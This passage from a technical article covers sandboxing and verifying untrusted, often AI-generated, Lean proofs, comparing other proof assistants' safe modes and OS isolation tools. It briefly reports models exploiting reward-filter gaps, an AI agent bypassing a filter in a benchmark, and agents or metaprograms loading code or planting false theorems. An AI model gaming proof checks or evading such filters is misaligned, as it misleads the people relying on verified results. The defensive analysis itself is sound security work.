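Retries also give a model more chances to find a gap in the filter, and training can teach it to keep exploiting a gap it found by chance, as the LongCat team discovered. For this reason, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest available verification in the reward, along with an up-to-date Lean version and an axiom check.

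The filter does less to protect the machine. It can stop careless or crude code from running, and an allowlist that covers imports, commands and tactics can stop much more. But Carneiro needed little more than an hour to get around a list that experienced users had just put together, and an AI agent has since used a similar trick in a benchmark. An operator should therefore choose the sandbox as if there were no filter.

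## Restricting what the language lets a proof do

A filter has to recognise dangerous code by its text. The alternative is to change Lean itself so that a file may contain any code, but attempts to delete a document, start a program or open a network connection fail. Disguising the code would then not help an attacker, because the limit applies to the operation itself, however the code is written.

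Jovan Gerbscheid argued in *lockdown mode* that it is reasonable to build such a safety net into Lean, because most users will never set up a sandbox but may well run untrusted code. A company that checks thousands of AI-written proofs can pay an engineer to isolate them, but a mathematician with a stack of student projects, like Buzzard, probably won't bother.

The safety net would also have to be on by default. People careful enough to switch on a safe mode would probably use a sandbox anyway, so an optional mode would mostly help people who are already protected. TeX Live's short list of approved programs helps even users who have never heard of shell escape. The need may also grow. Mathlib is the only major Lean library today, but the lockdown proposal anticipates more mathematical libraries and aims to let people install them without risking a virus or stolen data.

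Other proof assistants have faced the same problem, and their designs range from a proof format that contains no programs to one in which every proof is a program.

### Agda's safe mode

Agda is a programming language and proof assistant with a logic broadly similar to Lean's. Its metaprograms have a much smaller set of operations than Lean's. Agda's *Reflection* chapter lists the type-checker operations available to a metaprogram, including comparing two terms, working out a term's type, simplifying a term, declaring a new function, and printing a debugging message. None of these deletes a file or opens a network connection, whereas a Lean metaprogram can call any `IO` function.

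The one exception is `execTC`, an operation that runs an external program and is intended for uses such as calling external solvers. The metaprogram supplies the program's name, arguments and input text, and gets back its exit code and printed output. According to the Agda manual (2026), allowing arbitrary system calls would be ill-advised, so Agda imposes two conditions. Someone has to turn on the option `--allow-exec`, and the program has to be listed in `~/.agda/executables`, a file of trusted programs in the user's home directory.

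The first condition does not stop a hostile file, because the file can turn on `--allow-exec` itself with a pragma, which is an instruction inside the source file. The list is the barrier because the user writes it. If the list is empty, there is nothing to run. If it contains a solver, any file can call that solver with whatever arguments its author chooses, and whether this is harmless depends on the solver. A user who put a command shell on the list would have no protection left.

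The option `--safe` closes this route, since Agda does not allow it together with `--allow-exec`. Its main purpose is logical. The *Safe Agda* chapter describes it as disabling features that could lead to inconsistencies, such as postulates (Agda's axioms), unfinished proofs and definitions that skip the termination check. Every module that a safe module imports must also be safe, so an author cannot move a forbidden feature into a dependency. Metaprograms can't get around the rules either, because the operation that declares a postulate fails when the user has passed `--safe` on the command line. Someone checking another person's file should pass the option there rather than rely on the author to include it.

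Users give up quite a lot in exchange. Safe files cannot call solvers or use several experimental features, such as rewrite rules that extend Agda's built-in evaluation. They also cannot assume the law of excluded middle as an axiom, so a classical mathematician has to pass it through the proofs as an explicit hypothesis. `--safe` rejects even the manual's "Hello world" program, because it declares its printing function as a postulate and uses a `COMPILE` pragma to connect that function to Haskell code, both of which are forbidden. This last restriction matters little to someone who only wants to check proofs, because the program runs only after a separate compilation step.

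### Rocq's plugins and output files

Rocq, formerly called Coq, falls between Agda and Lean. Developers extend it with plugins written in OCaml, a general-purpose programming language, and load them with the command `Declare ML Module`. A plugin can do anything the user can do. According to the documentation of Rocq's *Module Mltop*, a plugin can register an initialisation function, which runs when a file declares the plugin and again when another file loads that file. Importing a file is therefore enough to run code, as with Lean's `initialize` blocks.

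A Rocq source file, however, cannot contain the plugin. According to Rocq's *vernacular commands* chapter, the command that loads it accepts only names that OCaml's library finder can locate, so someone must first have compiled the plugin and put it on the search path. An AI model that submits a single file can load only the plugins already on the machine, but a coding agent that controls the whole project, including its build scripts, can add its own.

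Rocq's ordinary features depend on plugins, so an operator can't ban them all. Ltac, the usual language for writing tactics, is a plugin, and importing the standard arithmetic library loads another for the `ring` tactic. The practical policy is to approve a fixed set of installed plugins and reject all others.

Some built-in commands also write to the disk without any new plugin. `Redirect` sends a command's output to a file whose name ends in `.out`, and `Profile` can write a trace to a file ending in `.json`. Many programs keep their settings in `.json` files, so overwriting one could do damage. According to the manual, the option `-output-directory` applies only to relative file names, so a proof file can still write elsewhere by giving a full path. The source file *g_extraction.mlg* also defines commands that translate Rocq definitions into OCaml. One of them, `Extraction TestCompile`,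 writes the result to a temporary file and compiles it, so checking a proof can start a compiler.

The most dangerous command is `Drop`, which leaves Rocq for an OCaml prompt where the user can run any code. It works only in a special debugging version of Rocq. Rocq has no single switch like Agda's `--safe`, so an operator has to restrict each of these features separately.

Jason Hu, in *Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*, asked on Rocq's forum whether other proof assistants share Lean's problem of malicious tactics that get false statements accepted. Hu was inclined to believe that Rocq's design prevents this, but had not written plugins. Rocq's *coq commands* chapter is more cautious and warns that custom tactics can introduce ill-typed code, so nobody can guarantee that the compiled libraries are correct. Rocq provides a separate checking program for that reason.

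### Isabelle's secure mode, 2006 to 2016

Isabelle is the closest precedent for the Lean proposals, because it had a secure mode for almost ten years before its developers removed it. Its proof files, called theories, can contain code in the programming language ML, which runs while Isabelle reads the file. Makarius Wenzel, one of its developers, added the secure mode to *isabelle-process* in October 2006 as the option `-S`, with the description "disallow critical operations".

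In the source file *Pure/General/secure.ML*, Makarius Wenzel defined a flag that started as false. Functions that evaluated ML source or ran shell commands checked the flag first and stopped with an error if it was true. Isabelle's standard proof methods could still work with the flag set to true because they had been compiled beforehand, but authors could no longer write new ones inside a theory.

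In February 2013, Joachim Breitner, who now works on Lean, was planning a course at Karlsruhe and asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether a server could safely check students' Isabelle homework automatically (Breitner, 2013). Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, at first saw no harm in it. In Isabelle, ML's type system lets code outside the kernel create theorems only through the kernel's functions, so a student could not simply forge one. Makarius replied with a single line of ML that ran a shell command. Paulson then agreed that a student might erase the professor's files, but thought faking a finished proof would take very clever system calls. Tjark Weber disagreed that faking a proof would be so hard, since ML code can intercept what the kernel reports to the user or start another process that alters Isabelle's memory.

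Breitner was mainly worried about files and the network, and asked whether `-S` would be sufficient. Makarius said that it would be, to some extent, because it made doing bad things harder. Over the following day the participants found three gaps:

- The command `export_code`, which writes generated programs to disk, could still overwrite files in other folders.
- A theory could import any other theory file whose location its author knew, which on a homework server might belong to another student.
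- Breitner had to switch to batch processing so that Isabelle would report unfinished proofs, and in the new set-up `-S` had no effect at all, because of the way the start-up script assembled its arguments.

The third gap is the most worrying for anyone who wants a safe mode, because the option still existed and looked as if it was on. Breitner worked around the gap by setting the flag directly. He also wrote a small patch that stopped Isabelle from opening files for writing in secure mode. He asked for a similar change in a future release so that nobody could forget to apply the patch when upgrading the server.

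Makarius rejected the patch. He called it "futile" to isolate a process's file access from inside the program and said this was a job for the operating system. The secure mode only covered a few well-defined ways of adding code to Isabelle. The web service at Nijmegen that had prompted the option had always run Isabelle in an external sandbox as well. Makarius had written earlier in the discussion that a much stricter version of ML was possible in principle, but nobody was paying to have it built and maintained.

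The change *removed pointless option* (2016) took the option off the command line on March 8, 2016, on the grounds that the mode was meant for web services, not command-line tools. Ten days later, Makarius deleted the rest of the mode in *discontinued slightly odd "secure" mode* (2016).

### HOL Light and Metamath

HOL Light does not separate proof scripts from general-purpose code. Its users work in an OCaml session, and a proof script is an OCaml program that calls the prover's functions. The same script can call OCaml's functions for deleting files or starting programs, and disabling OCaml to prevent this would also disable the proofs.

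Earlier systems were more restrictive. Makarius contrasts the HOL family with its ancestor, Cambridge LCF, in which proof scripts ran in a small ML interpreter that could only do symbolic calculation. Later developers ran the prover and users' scripts together in an off-the-shelf ML system, which gave them a full programming language and its libraries. Makarius thought this had created a few potential problems of trustworthiness, none of them really critical, but he was discussing the theorems, not the user's files.

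Metamath takes the opposite approach, and its proofs contain no programs at all. A Metamath file lists symbols, axioms and theorems, each with a label, and a proof is a sequence of labels. The standard introductory example proves that `t = t` from two axioms about equality and addition:

```text
th1 $p |- t = t $=
  tt tze tpl tt weq tt tt weq tt a2 tt tze tpl
  tt weq tt tze tpl tt weq tt tt weq wim tt a2
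  tt tze tpl tt tt a1 mp mp $.
```

The verifier reads the labels from left to right and keeps a stack of expressions. The label `tt` puts the term `t` on the stack and `tze` puts 0 on top of it. Then `tpl` replaces both with `( t + 0 )`. Labels such as `a2` apply an axiom, and `mp` applies the rule that Q follows from P and "P implies Q". The proof is valid if the stack ends up holding exactly the statement of the theorem.

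A hostile author can do little here. A file can make the verifier read another file, and a bug in the verifier could still be dangerous, but no label makes the verifier run a program. However, all automation has to happen somewhere else. Proving that `t` equals itself takes 34 labels, and an author who wants a computer to find such steps must first run a search tool and put only its output in the file.

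Lean's exported proof terms are data in much the same sense, but someone has to elaborate the source file to get them.

| System | Can checking a file run programs? | Switch or limit | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Yes, any program | None in the language | – |
| Agda | Only programs on the user's own list | `--safe`, or an empty list | External solvers; `--safe` also rules out axioms and some experimental features |
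| Rocq | Yes, through installed OCaml plugins and a compile command | No single switch; the operator chooses the plugins | Any plugin outside the approved set |
| Isabelle | Yes, through ML code in the file | None since 2016; previously `-S` | Under `-S`, new ML code in theories |
| HOL Light | Yes, because the script is an OCaml program | None | Banning OCaml would ban the proofs |
| Metamath | No | None needed | Tactics inside the file |

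Agda shows that a useful proof assistant can have a strict mode, but its developers only had to restrict one operation, because Agda's metaprograms never had general access to the machine. Lean's developers would have to restrict much more, because `IO` is available everywhere, and tactics, build configurations and Mathlib's own tools already use it.

Built-in switches give little help to someone who has to run several of these systems. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a website where beginners can try Isabelle, Lean, Rocq, HOL Light and the related HOL4 in a browser. Each prover runs in a virtual machine with no network connection, and the site also restricts which commands and imports visitors can use. These restrictions suit short introductory exercises. Visitors work on one document at a time, and the Lean version does not include Mathlib.

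### The lockdown proposal

On June 17, 2025, a user who has since deleted their account proposed a safe mode for Lean. In this lockdown mode, Lean would block all side effects, including file access, starting other programs and using the internet. It would then be "a proof assistant only", which the proposer considered its primary use. The mode would be on by default. Later versions could be less strict, with each package declaring the permissions it needs.

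Böving replied that anyone could already get the same result by running Lean in landrun, a Linux sandboxing tool, or any other sandbox. When Gerbscheid pointed out that most users would not do this, Böving raised two technical problems. First, native code can bypass any limits in Lean's own functions, so Lean would need help from the operating system or very deep restrictions on what Lake can do, which Böving thought unlikely for the foreseeable future. Second, he wrote that the average user is probably a mathematician on Windows, which as far as he knew has no way to forbid a single process from, say, opening a network connection.

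The proposer answered that the Chrome browser would not exist if Windows had no sandboxing mechanism. Browsers constantly run code from strangers, and few of their users have ever configured a sandbox. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, handles web pages in separate processes with restricted tokens. Windows uses a token to decide what a process may do, and a restricted token grants fewer rights than the user has. For Linux, the proposer suggested namespaces, which give a process its own limited view of the system. The proposer had no Mac and no plan for supporting one.

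Patrick Massot, a mathematician, objected to Böving's premise. He knew at most a handful of mathematicians who used Windows, and had never found one in his department when he needed to test Lean's installation instructions. If his experience is typical, the lack of a plan for macOS was a bigger gap than any on Windows.

The next day, Markus Himmel, who works on Lean, asked the proposer to write a formal request for comments before starting. He warned that the request would struggle to win approval, whatever the feature's merits. He said the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had sometimes struggled to maintain support for its four main platforms, even though the run-time system contains little platform-specific code. A sandbox would add much more such code, so the proposer would need a very good plan for maintaining it. The proposer decided to pursue a different design that would take more work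 at the start but less upkeep.

### Forbidding one kind of evaluation

Two weeks later, *Unsafe prohibition flag in `Elab.Term.Context`* (Aniva, 2025) proposed a much smaller change, an optional flag that would stop a proof from running arbitrary code while Lean elaborates it. The proposal started from `run_tac`, which runs a metaprogram inside a proof. Lean implements `run_tac` with the keyword `unsafe`, which marks code that skips the usual logical safeguards. With the flag on, `run_tac` and similar features would fail. Existing projects would not change, because the flag is optional.

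Aniva wanted to trust the people who write tactics and elaborators instead of "whatever thing wrote a proof". A proof could still use `simp` or any other tactic from an approved library, but could not supply its own code. Isabelle's secure mode made the same division. Such a flag would also do one job of a keyword filter more reliably, because it would apply after Lean had expanded the macros, just before the code ran.

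The flag would not cover the rest of the file. Aniva said from the start that top-level declarations could still run arbitrary code, so `#eval`, initialisation blocks and newly defined tactics would remain risks. The flag would suit a service that writes the whole file itself and accepts only a tactic body from the model, like the one in *Lean Graph Search*. It would give little protection to someone who downloads a complete project.

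Eric Wieser saw little sense in banning the keyword `unsafe`, because it does not mean "able to run the author's code". He thought it would be enough to ban `evalConst`, a lower-level function for evaluating a compiled definition. But some legitimate tactics evaluate part of the user's input, such as an expression that stands for a natural number. Aniva answered that a tactic's author could leave out the check after deciding that the evaluation was safe.

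This keeps useful tactics working, but it makes the protection depend on the judgment of everyone who writes a tactic that evaluates input. A library author who forgets the check, or wrongly decides it is unnecessary, removes the protection against every proof that can use the tactic. Putting the check in `evalConst` would avoid this, but would require finding and exempting the legitimate uses one by one.

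Aniva had already written the code and opened a pull request proposing the change to Lean. Kim Morrison replied that the proposal would need a much more detailed request for comments to make progress. Aniva opened an issue the same day, and the archived discussion ends there.

### Which part of the disagreement is technical

Fourteen minutes after Böving explained the problem with native code, the proposer agreed that Lean needed a mechanism from the operating system. This is clearly right for a whole project, because its author can have Lake compile and load C code.

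The case of a single file is less clear, because its author would first have to get a compiled library onto the machine and load it, and lockdown would block both steps. A limit inside Lean might therefore stop most attacks from a model that submits one file at a time. The developers would still have to forbid `unsafe` code in untrusted files, because it can treat a value as if it had a different type and so corrupt the memory of the Lean process. They would also have to remove the ordinary `IO` functions and review every new built-in function for side effects. These changes would make the language much closer to Agda, and the developers would have to keep it that way.

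The proposer had the stronger argument about Windows, since browsers do sandbox code there, but Lean might not be able to copy them easily. Chromium uses restricted processes and a more privileged one that carries out permitted requests for them. Lean reads and writes files throughout a build, so its developers would have to decide which process opens each file and what the restricted one may ask for. The proposer also never worked through Böving's example, a ban on network connections.

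Giving each package separate permissions has a technical problem that nobody mentioned in the discussion. Operating-system limits normally apply to a whole process, and Lean loads the tactics of all imported packages into the same process. If one package may use the network, code from the others can use it too. Enforcing different rules for different packages would require either separate processes or limits inside the language, and native code can bypass the language's limits.

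A default sandbox is still possible. Himmel objected to the work of maintaining one, and he said explicitly that his objection did not depend on the merits. Isabelle's history suggests that he was right to worry. Its secure mode was a few dozen lines long and needed no special code for each operating system, yet it had stopped working in one common set-up, and a user discovered the problem. A broken safe mode can be worse than none, because people who rely on it take fewer precautions. A small development team can reasonably prefer to leave isolation to tools whose maintainers work only on isolation.

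Blocking everything by default would break ordinary work. Lake has to download dependencies and write compiled files, and the tactic `bv_decide`, which comes with Lean, sends problems to an external solver. Everyone who uses such features would have to grant permissions, mostly for code that was never a threat. Without the default, a smaller number of people run a stranger's code with full access to their files, usually without knowing it. Gerbscheid and the proposer were thinking of this smaller group. Böving's first reply relies on the assumption that people in this group can protect themselves, but the reaction to Carneiro's advice in 2022 suggests that many won't.

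Official advice still leaves the decision to the user. The Lean Language Reference describes a sandbox in Lake, but Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* page still has its warning about arbitrary code. In October 2026, sixteen months after the lockdown proposal, Nagashima cited that warning as a reason to run the provers on a server instead of on beginners' computers.

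## Isolating the process with the operating system

A C function linked into a tactic can bypass every limit in Lean, but like any other code, it must make a system call to open a file or a network connection. A system call is a request to the operating-system kernel, which controls the disk, the network and the running processes. Lean's own `IO` functions make the same system calls, so a limit at the kernel level covers all the code in a process, whatever its language.

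This is why Böving, in *lockdown mode*, thought Lean would need help from the operating system. The virtual machine that Lean's developers recommend also works outside the language to limit what the code can do. Several simpler tools do the same, but they let the code reach more of the computer.

### A separate user account

The oldest method is to run Lean under an account used only for this purpose. Operating systems record an owner for every file and let the owner decide who else may read or change it. If the account owns nothing except one working folder, the code can't delete the operator's documents or read login keys that only the operator may open. This method doesn't slow Lean down, and it works on Linux, macOS and Windows.

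The account can still read any file readable to everyone, connect to the internet, and use up the machine's memory. Two jobs that share the account can also change each other's files.

Running Lean as an administrator is much riskier than running it as an ordinary user, because an administrator can override file permissions and often the sandbox. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool's guarantees hold only if the user running it is not privileged.

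### System-call filters and the 2022 plan for Lake

On Linux, a process can give up system calls it doesn't need by installing a filter through a feature called seccomp. Linux then applies the filter to every call that the process and its children make. The filter can check which call it is and the numbers passed with it.

This works well for network access. To communicate, a program first creates a socket, which is an endpoint for a connection. The call that creates it includes a number for the type of socket, so a filter can block internet sockets and allow others. Files are harder to filter, because the call that opens a file contains the memory address of the file's name instead of the name itself, and the filter can't look up the name. It can stop a process from opening any files at all, but it can't allow one folder and forbid another.

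Böving's 2022 plan was to have Lake install a seccomp filter before loading any user code. Mac objected that Lean needs to read, write and map files to compile anything. A filter that permits these calls permits them on every file the user can access. Seccomp also exists only on Linux, while Lake runs on Windows too.

Böving then asked whether Linux had anything like `unveil`, a feature of the OpenBSD operating system that limits a program to certain folders. Gabriel Ebner suggested wrapping Lake in a container tool. Nobody in the discussion mentioned Landlock, a similar feature that had been part of Linux since version 5.13, released the previous June.

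The plan had another weakness that nobody raised. Projects were to turn the filter on with a setting in their Lake configuration, but the author of an untrusted project writes that configuration and could leave the setting off. The recipient has to control the setting, as they do with Agda's list of trusted programs.

Filters also have trouble with newer parts of Linux. Lix (2024), a package manager that builds software in a sandbox, blocked all of `io_uring`, an interface for submitting many operations to Linux at once. A sandbox cannot allow some `io_uring` operations and forbid others, and Linux's developers regularly add new ones. Seccomp is most useful alongside a tool that controls files, which is why Docker, the best-known container system, applies a seccomp filter by default.

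### Landlock and landrun

Landlock does what Böving was looking for. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a process can restrict itself without administrator rights. It first lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing files or opening TCP connections (the kind most internet services use). It then adds exceptions, such as permission to read everything in `/usr`, and applies the rules to itself. From then on, Linux blocks every listed action that has no exception, both for that process and for any program it starts. The process can add more restrictions but can never remove any.

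Lean doesn't have to support Landlock, because the tool landrun applies the Landlock rules to itself and then starts any command the user names. Lake, Lean and any C code in a tactic inherit those rules. Zouuup's *Landrun* states that a user who specifies no permissions gets a sandbox that denies all access. Separate options grant permission to read files, write files or run programs in a folder. The sandboxed command receives only the environment variables the user lists, so it doesn't get access tokens stored in the others.

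Landlock cannot yet restrict some file operations, including looking up a file's size and changing its permissions. Sandboxed code that cannot read a private file could therefore still find out that it exists or make it readable to other accounts. The process can also keep using any files it opened before applying the rules. landrun's documentation describes network limits for TCP only. Landlock added limits for UDP, the other main way of sending data over the internet, in its tenth version, but a tool has to request them. landrun also sets no limit on memory or running time.

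Landlock's protections also depend on the kernel version, and it can restrict TCP connections only on Linux 6.7 or later. By default, landrun requires every protection the user asked for, but its `--best-effort` option applies only those the kernel supports. With this option, landrun runs the program without network restrictions on Linux 6.2 to 6.6, and without any sandbox on versions before 5.13. Isabelle's secure mode failed in a similar way, appearing to be on while doing nothing.

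### How Mathlib builds code from strangers

Anyone can propose a change to Mathlib, and the project's servers then compile it automatically. In Chen (2025), *CI errors in "build pr-branch tools" step*, a discussion of failed builds, Damiano Testa quoted the landrun settings for the stage that downloads a proposal's dependencies:

| Resource | What the download stage may use |
|---|---|
| Writing | `/dev`, which holds device files, and the proposal's `.lake` folder |
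| Reading and running programs | `/etc`, `/usr`, the Lean installation and the build server's working folder |
| Environment variables | `PATH`, `HOME` and `GITHUB_OUTPUT` |
| Network | Unrestricted |

Fetching the dependencies requires network access, but it may also run the proposer's code, because the fetch command has to load Mathlib's Lake configuration, which is a Lean program. A hostile proposal could send out anything it can read, so the folders it can read must not contain secrets.

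Compiling doesn't require a network connection if all the necessary packages have already been downloaded. In June 2025, the maintainers added a stage that built some of a proposal's tools inside landrun, and several builds failed. Lake was trying to download a package called `plausible`, and Git stopped with an error, probably because landrun was blocking the connection. Chen asked whether a separate step could download the package first, and the maintainers removed the new stage in the meantime. This problem is typical of sandboxing Lean, because Lake automatically downloads missing packages during a build.

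Later features have also had to work within the sandbox. tydeu (2026) proposed using Lake's artifact cache for Mathlib's builds, with the cache stored inside `.lake` because landrun already allowed writing there.

### The gap for local sockets

Programs on the same computer often communicate through local sockets, also called Unix domain sockets. A background service listens on one, and other programs connect to it to send requests. These connections don't use the network, so TCP rules don't affect them.

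Until its ninth version, Landlock could not stop a process from connecting to a local socket that appears as a file on disk, so code inside landrun could still reach services outside it. Such a service runs with its own permissions, and a request to it might have effects that the sandbox is supposed to prevent.

Comparator's documentation closes the gap by starting the tool through systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux distributions, with this setting:

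```text
RestrictAddressFamilies=~AF_UNIX
```

`AF_UNIX` means local sockets, and the tilde means "all types except this one". systemd enforces the setting with a seccomp filter, which works because the socket type is one of the numbers a filter can check. The setting also blocks local sockets that programs inside the sandbox might use to communicate with each other.

The permanent fix is in Linux itself, where Noack (2026), in *UNIX connect() control by pathname and scope*, introduced a Landlock permission for connecting to these sockets. A sandboxed process without this permission gets an error when it tries to connect to one, unless the socket was created inside the same sandbox. Salaün lists the permission under Landlock's ninth version, which is part of Linux 7.1.

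Updating Linux may not be enough. Landlock restricts only the actions that a program lists, so an older copy of landrun that doesn't support the new permission would leave the gap open even on an updated system. Keeping the systemd setting is sensible until a test shows that the connection fails without it. Linux developer Jarkko Sakkinen built both methods into Landstrip, another sandboxing tool, which uses the new permission where Linux offers it and a seccomp filter elsewhere.

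### Containers

A container gives a process its own view of the system, which Linux builds from namespaces. One namespace controls which files the process can see, another which network connections, and a third which other running processes. If the operator leaves the home directory out of the file namespace, code in the container has no path to it. An empty network namespace removes internet access, including UDP.

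In 2022, Ebner suggested bubblewrap, a tool that builds small containers from a single command. His command made the current project writable, made the Lean installation and a few system folders read-only, and left out the rest of the home directory, so the student's code would not have found Buzzard's keys. But the command didn't create a separate network namespace or clear the environment variables, so the code could still have sent the project and any tokens stored in the environment over the network.

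Docker instead starts each container from an image, a package that contains a small Linux system and the programs to run. This is convenient for a service that checks many files, because every job can start from the same image. Luis Scoccola said in a reply to Voss that he used Docker for AI agents that translate mathematics into Lean. By default, Docker containers have network access and no memory limit, so the operator has to turn off the network and set a limit.

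What an operator adds to a container matters more than the tool used to build it. A process can still connect to a local socket inside a read-only folder, so folders that contain service sockets should not be mounted in the container.

All the containers on a machine share its operating-system kernel, so a serious kernel bug can break every limit on them at once. According to Slashdot's *New Linux 'Copy Fail' Vulnerability Enables Root Access On Major Distros*, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 let an ordinary user become administrator with a 732-byte script. It affected major Linux distributions with kernels shipped since 2017. The reader who submitted the story wrote that a version of the exploit for escaping containers such as Docker was promised soon. Installing updates promptly helps, but no fix for this flaw was available for nearly nine years.

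Containers can make this problem slightly worse. According to the release notes for bubblewrap 0.12, the tool now depends on a Linux feature called unprivileged user namespaces. Inside such a namespace, an ordinary user has an administrator's powers over that namespace alone, which gives the user access to parts of the operating-system kernel that are normally off limits. An operator can forbid sandboxed code from creating more of these namespaces by using either a bubblewrap option or Landlock's twelfth version.

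### Virtual machines

If a Lean file exploits a bug in a virtual machine's operating-system kernel, it gains control only of that virtual machine, called the guest. To reach the real machine, called the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware or in another connection between guest and host. Shared folders and clipboards are such connections, so an operator should turn them off.

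ProofStudio, the website for trying five proof assistants, is the most detailed published example for Lean. Nagashima builds its virtual machines with QEMU and KVM, standard virtualisation tools on Linux, and gives them no network interface. A manager program outside the machines serves the website and exchanges proof text and results with them through a dedicated QEMU channel. The manager also handles the keys that some visitors enter for paid language models, so the keys never have to enter a machine that runs untrusted proofs. When a visitor leaves, the service destroys the machine and replaces it with a clean one.

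Nagashima says the virtual machines and the source filter reduce what a hostile proof can reach, but nobody has formally verified the isolation. He cites PwnEscape, a flaw in Linux's networking code that let researchers break out of a virtual machine on their test systems. The reported attack went through a virtual network connection, which ProofStudio's machines don't have, but a flaw in any of the other connections between guest and host could still allow an escape.

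The main drawbacks of virtual machines are their memory use and starting time. On a server with 64 GiB of memory, ProofStudio's default configuration can run four at once. It fills up to three free places with machines prepared in advance for Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4, so that visitors don't have to wait. Lean starts quickly enough to launch on demand. Giving each proof a new machine is less practical for an automated system that tries thousands of proofs, which would probably run a batch of containers inside one virtual machine instead.

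A virtual machine is also the best place to open an untrusted project in an editor. If only the Lean process is sandboxed, the editor runs outside the sandbox and acts on messages from that process. A participant in Rust Internals' *Build Security* pointed out this problem for Rust, where the protocol between editors and language tools may assume that the tool is trustworthy. If the editor also runs in the virtual machine, compromising it exposes nothing valuable.

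### Choosing between them

| Tool | Files | Network | Shares the host's operating-system kernel | Cost in speed | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Whatever the account may open | Open | Yes | None | Linux, macOS, Windows |
| seccomp | Cannot distinguish folders | Can block sockets by type | Yes | Very small | Linux |
| Landlock through landrun | Only listed folders, with some gaps | TCP limits only | Yes | Very small | Linux |
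| Container | Only folders the operator adds | None, if the operator removes it | Yes | Small | Linux; inside a virtual machine elsewhere |
| Virtual machine | Its own disk | None, if it has no network device | No | Start-up time and reserved memory | Linux, macOS, Windows |

Landlock may be the most realistic choice for a Linux user who would otherwise run Lean with no protection. Jarkko Sakkinen compared tools for sandboxing AI agents and found Landlock easier to deploy than a bubblewrap container and more tolerant of failures. Containers hide more of the system, and Lean's own tools are starting to use them. According to Palomar, a registry of Lean formalisations, the version of Comparator that ships with Lean from 4.35.0-rc2 uses bubblewrap.

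On macOS and Windows, the practical choice is a virtual machine. Docker Desktop starts one in the background on these systems to run Linux containers. Böving doubted in 2025 that Windows had suitable limits for a single process, but Sakkinen says Landstrip supports Windows and macOS as fully as Linux. A built-in sandbox for Lean may therefore be more feasible than it seemed then, although someone would still have to maintain it.

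### A recipe for one untrusted file

A bubblewrap container inside a disposable virtual machine is the safest practical place to run a `Solution.lean` file that imports Mathlib and that nobody has read.

The operator prepares the virtual machine once, while it still has a network connection. They install one exact version of Lean in `/opt/lean` and a matching compiled copy of Mathlib in `/opt/library`. They also create an account called `checker` that owns only the folder `/srv/job`. Then they shut the machine down and keep its disk image as a clean original.

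For each job, they start the machine with QEMU's options `-nic none`, which leaves out the network device, and `-snapshot`, which makes all changes to the disk temporary. They copy the file into `/srv/job` through a channel like ProofStudio's and run this command as the guest's administrator:

```sh
systemd-run --uid=checker --wait --pipe --collect \
  -p MemoryMax=16G -p MemorySwapMax=0 \
  -p TasksMax=256 -p RuntimeMaxSec=30min \
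  bwrap --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns --clearenv \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr \
    --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --ro-bind /opt/lean /opt/lean \
    --ro-bind /opt/library /opt/library \
    --proc /proc --dev /dev \
    --bind /srv/job /job --remount-ro / \
    --setenv LEAN_PATH "$LIBRARY_DIRS" --chdir /job \
    /opt/lean/bin/lean -o Solution.olean Solution.lean
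```

`LIBRARY_DIRS` stands for the list of folders that contain the compiled files of Mathlib and its dependencies. The numbers are examples, and the virtual machine needs somewhat more memory than the limit.

**The toolchain.** The last line calls one installed copy of Lean by its full path, so a `lean-toolchain` file sent with the proof can't select an older release with a known soundness bug. The version also has to match the library, because Lean can't load .olean files from a different release. The security document for lean-eval, a benchmark from Lean's GitHub organisation (leanprover), goes further and fixes every outside tool to an exact commit. A version tag isn't enough, because the tool's publisher can move it to different code.

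The command also avoids Lake, a build tool that a single file doesn't need, so no project configuration or update hook can run. A project with many files would need Lake inside the container, with its dependencies already in place.

`--ro-bind` makes Lean and Mathlib visible but read-only, so code in the file can't add a false lemma to the library or replace the checker. It also avoids the need to copy them. Palomar's template project, which depends on Mathlib, took up about 7.7 GiB across roughly 123,000 files once built.

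Lean has to save its result, so the code can change one folder on disk, `/job`. `--remount-ro /` makes the top level of the container read-only as well. A little temporary space remains under `/dev`, but it is in memory and counts towards the memory limit. The operator should keep the original `Solution.lean` outside the machine, since the code can rewrite the copy in `/job`.

**Network and secrets.** `--unshare-all` gives the container an empty network namespace. The virtual machine has no network device, but if someone later adds one, the container will still be cut off. `--clearenv` removes all environment variables, and the command then sets the one Lean needs to find its library. lean-eval also uses a short list of permitted variables. Removing known secrets by name would miss new kinds of tokens. The virtual machine should never contain any keys.

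**Memory, processes and time.** Limits on memory, processes and time have to come from outside Lean. A file can turn off Lean's own limit on elaboration effort with one line, and that limit never applied to other programs the file starts. systemd puts the container's processes into one group and applies the limits to the group. Without the ban on swap space, a file that ran out of memory could severely slow the machine by moving data to the disk. The process limit guards against programs that keep starting copies of themselves. Yuan (2025) wrote one as a joke in *Fork bomb in Lean* and warned that it would freeze the reader's computer.

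When the time runs out or Lean finishes normally, systemd stops everything still running in the group, including any program that Lean started. Otherwise, a leftover program could change the compiled result before anyone checked it. lean-eval instead prevents this with a sandbox that allows `lean` to start but no shell or other utility. When leanprover tested the sandbox in May 2026, every attempt to start something else failed.

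**Disposal.** After copying out the result, the operator shuts down the virtual machine, and QEMU discards every change to its disk, so nothing this file left there can affect the next one. The result is still untrusted data, and opening the project in an ordinary editor on the host would bypass the isolation.

Linux users who don't want to run a virtual machine can run the same `systemd-run` command directly on their computer. The command still protects personal files and keys from ordinary hostile code, but a flaw like Copy Fail could defeat that protection.

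Whichever version they choose, they should test it before trusting it. lean-eval's test builds a harmless file that tries to write in five places, and passes only if the write to the one permitted place succeeds and the other four fail. Another test puts fake passwords and tokens in the environment and checks that Lean can't read them. leanprover runs both tests before evaluating any submission, because an update to Linux, Lean or landrun could weaken the sandbox without producing an error message.

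## Checking the proof in a process that never ran it

The bubblewrap recipe produces a file called `Solution.olean` and perhaps a message that the build succeeded. Neither is evidence of a valid proof, because the author's code ran in the same process as the kernel and could have printed the message itself and written anything into the file.

A stricter sandbox would not stop Limperg's metaprogram from planting a false theorem. The metaprogram needs no network connection or access to anyone's documents, so it would run just as well in a virtual machine, and Lean would report the same false success.

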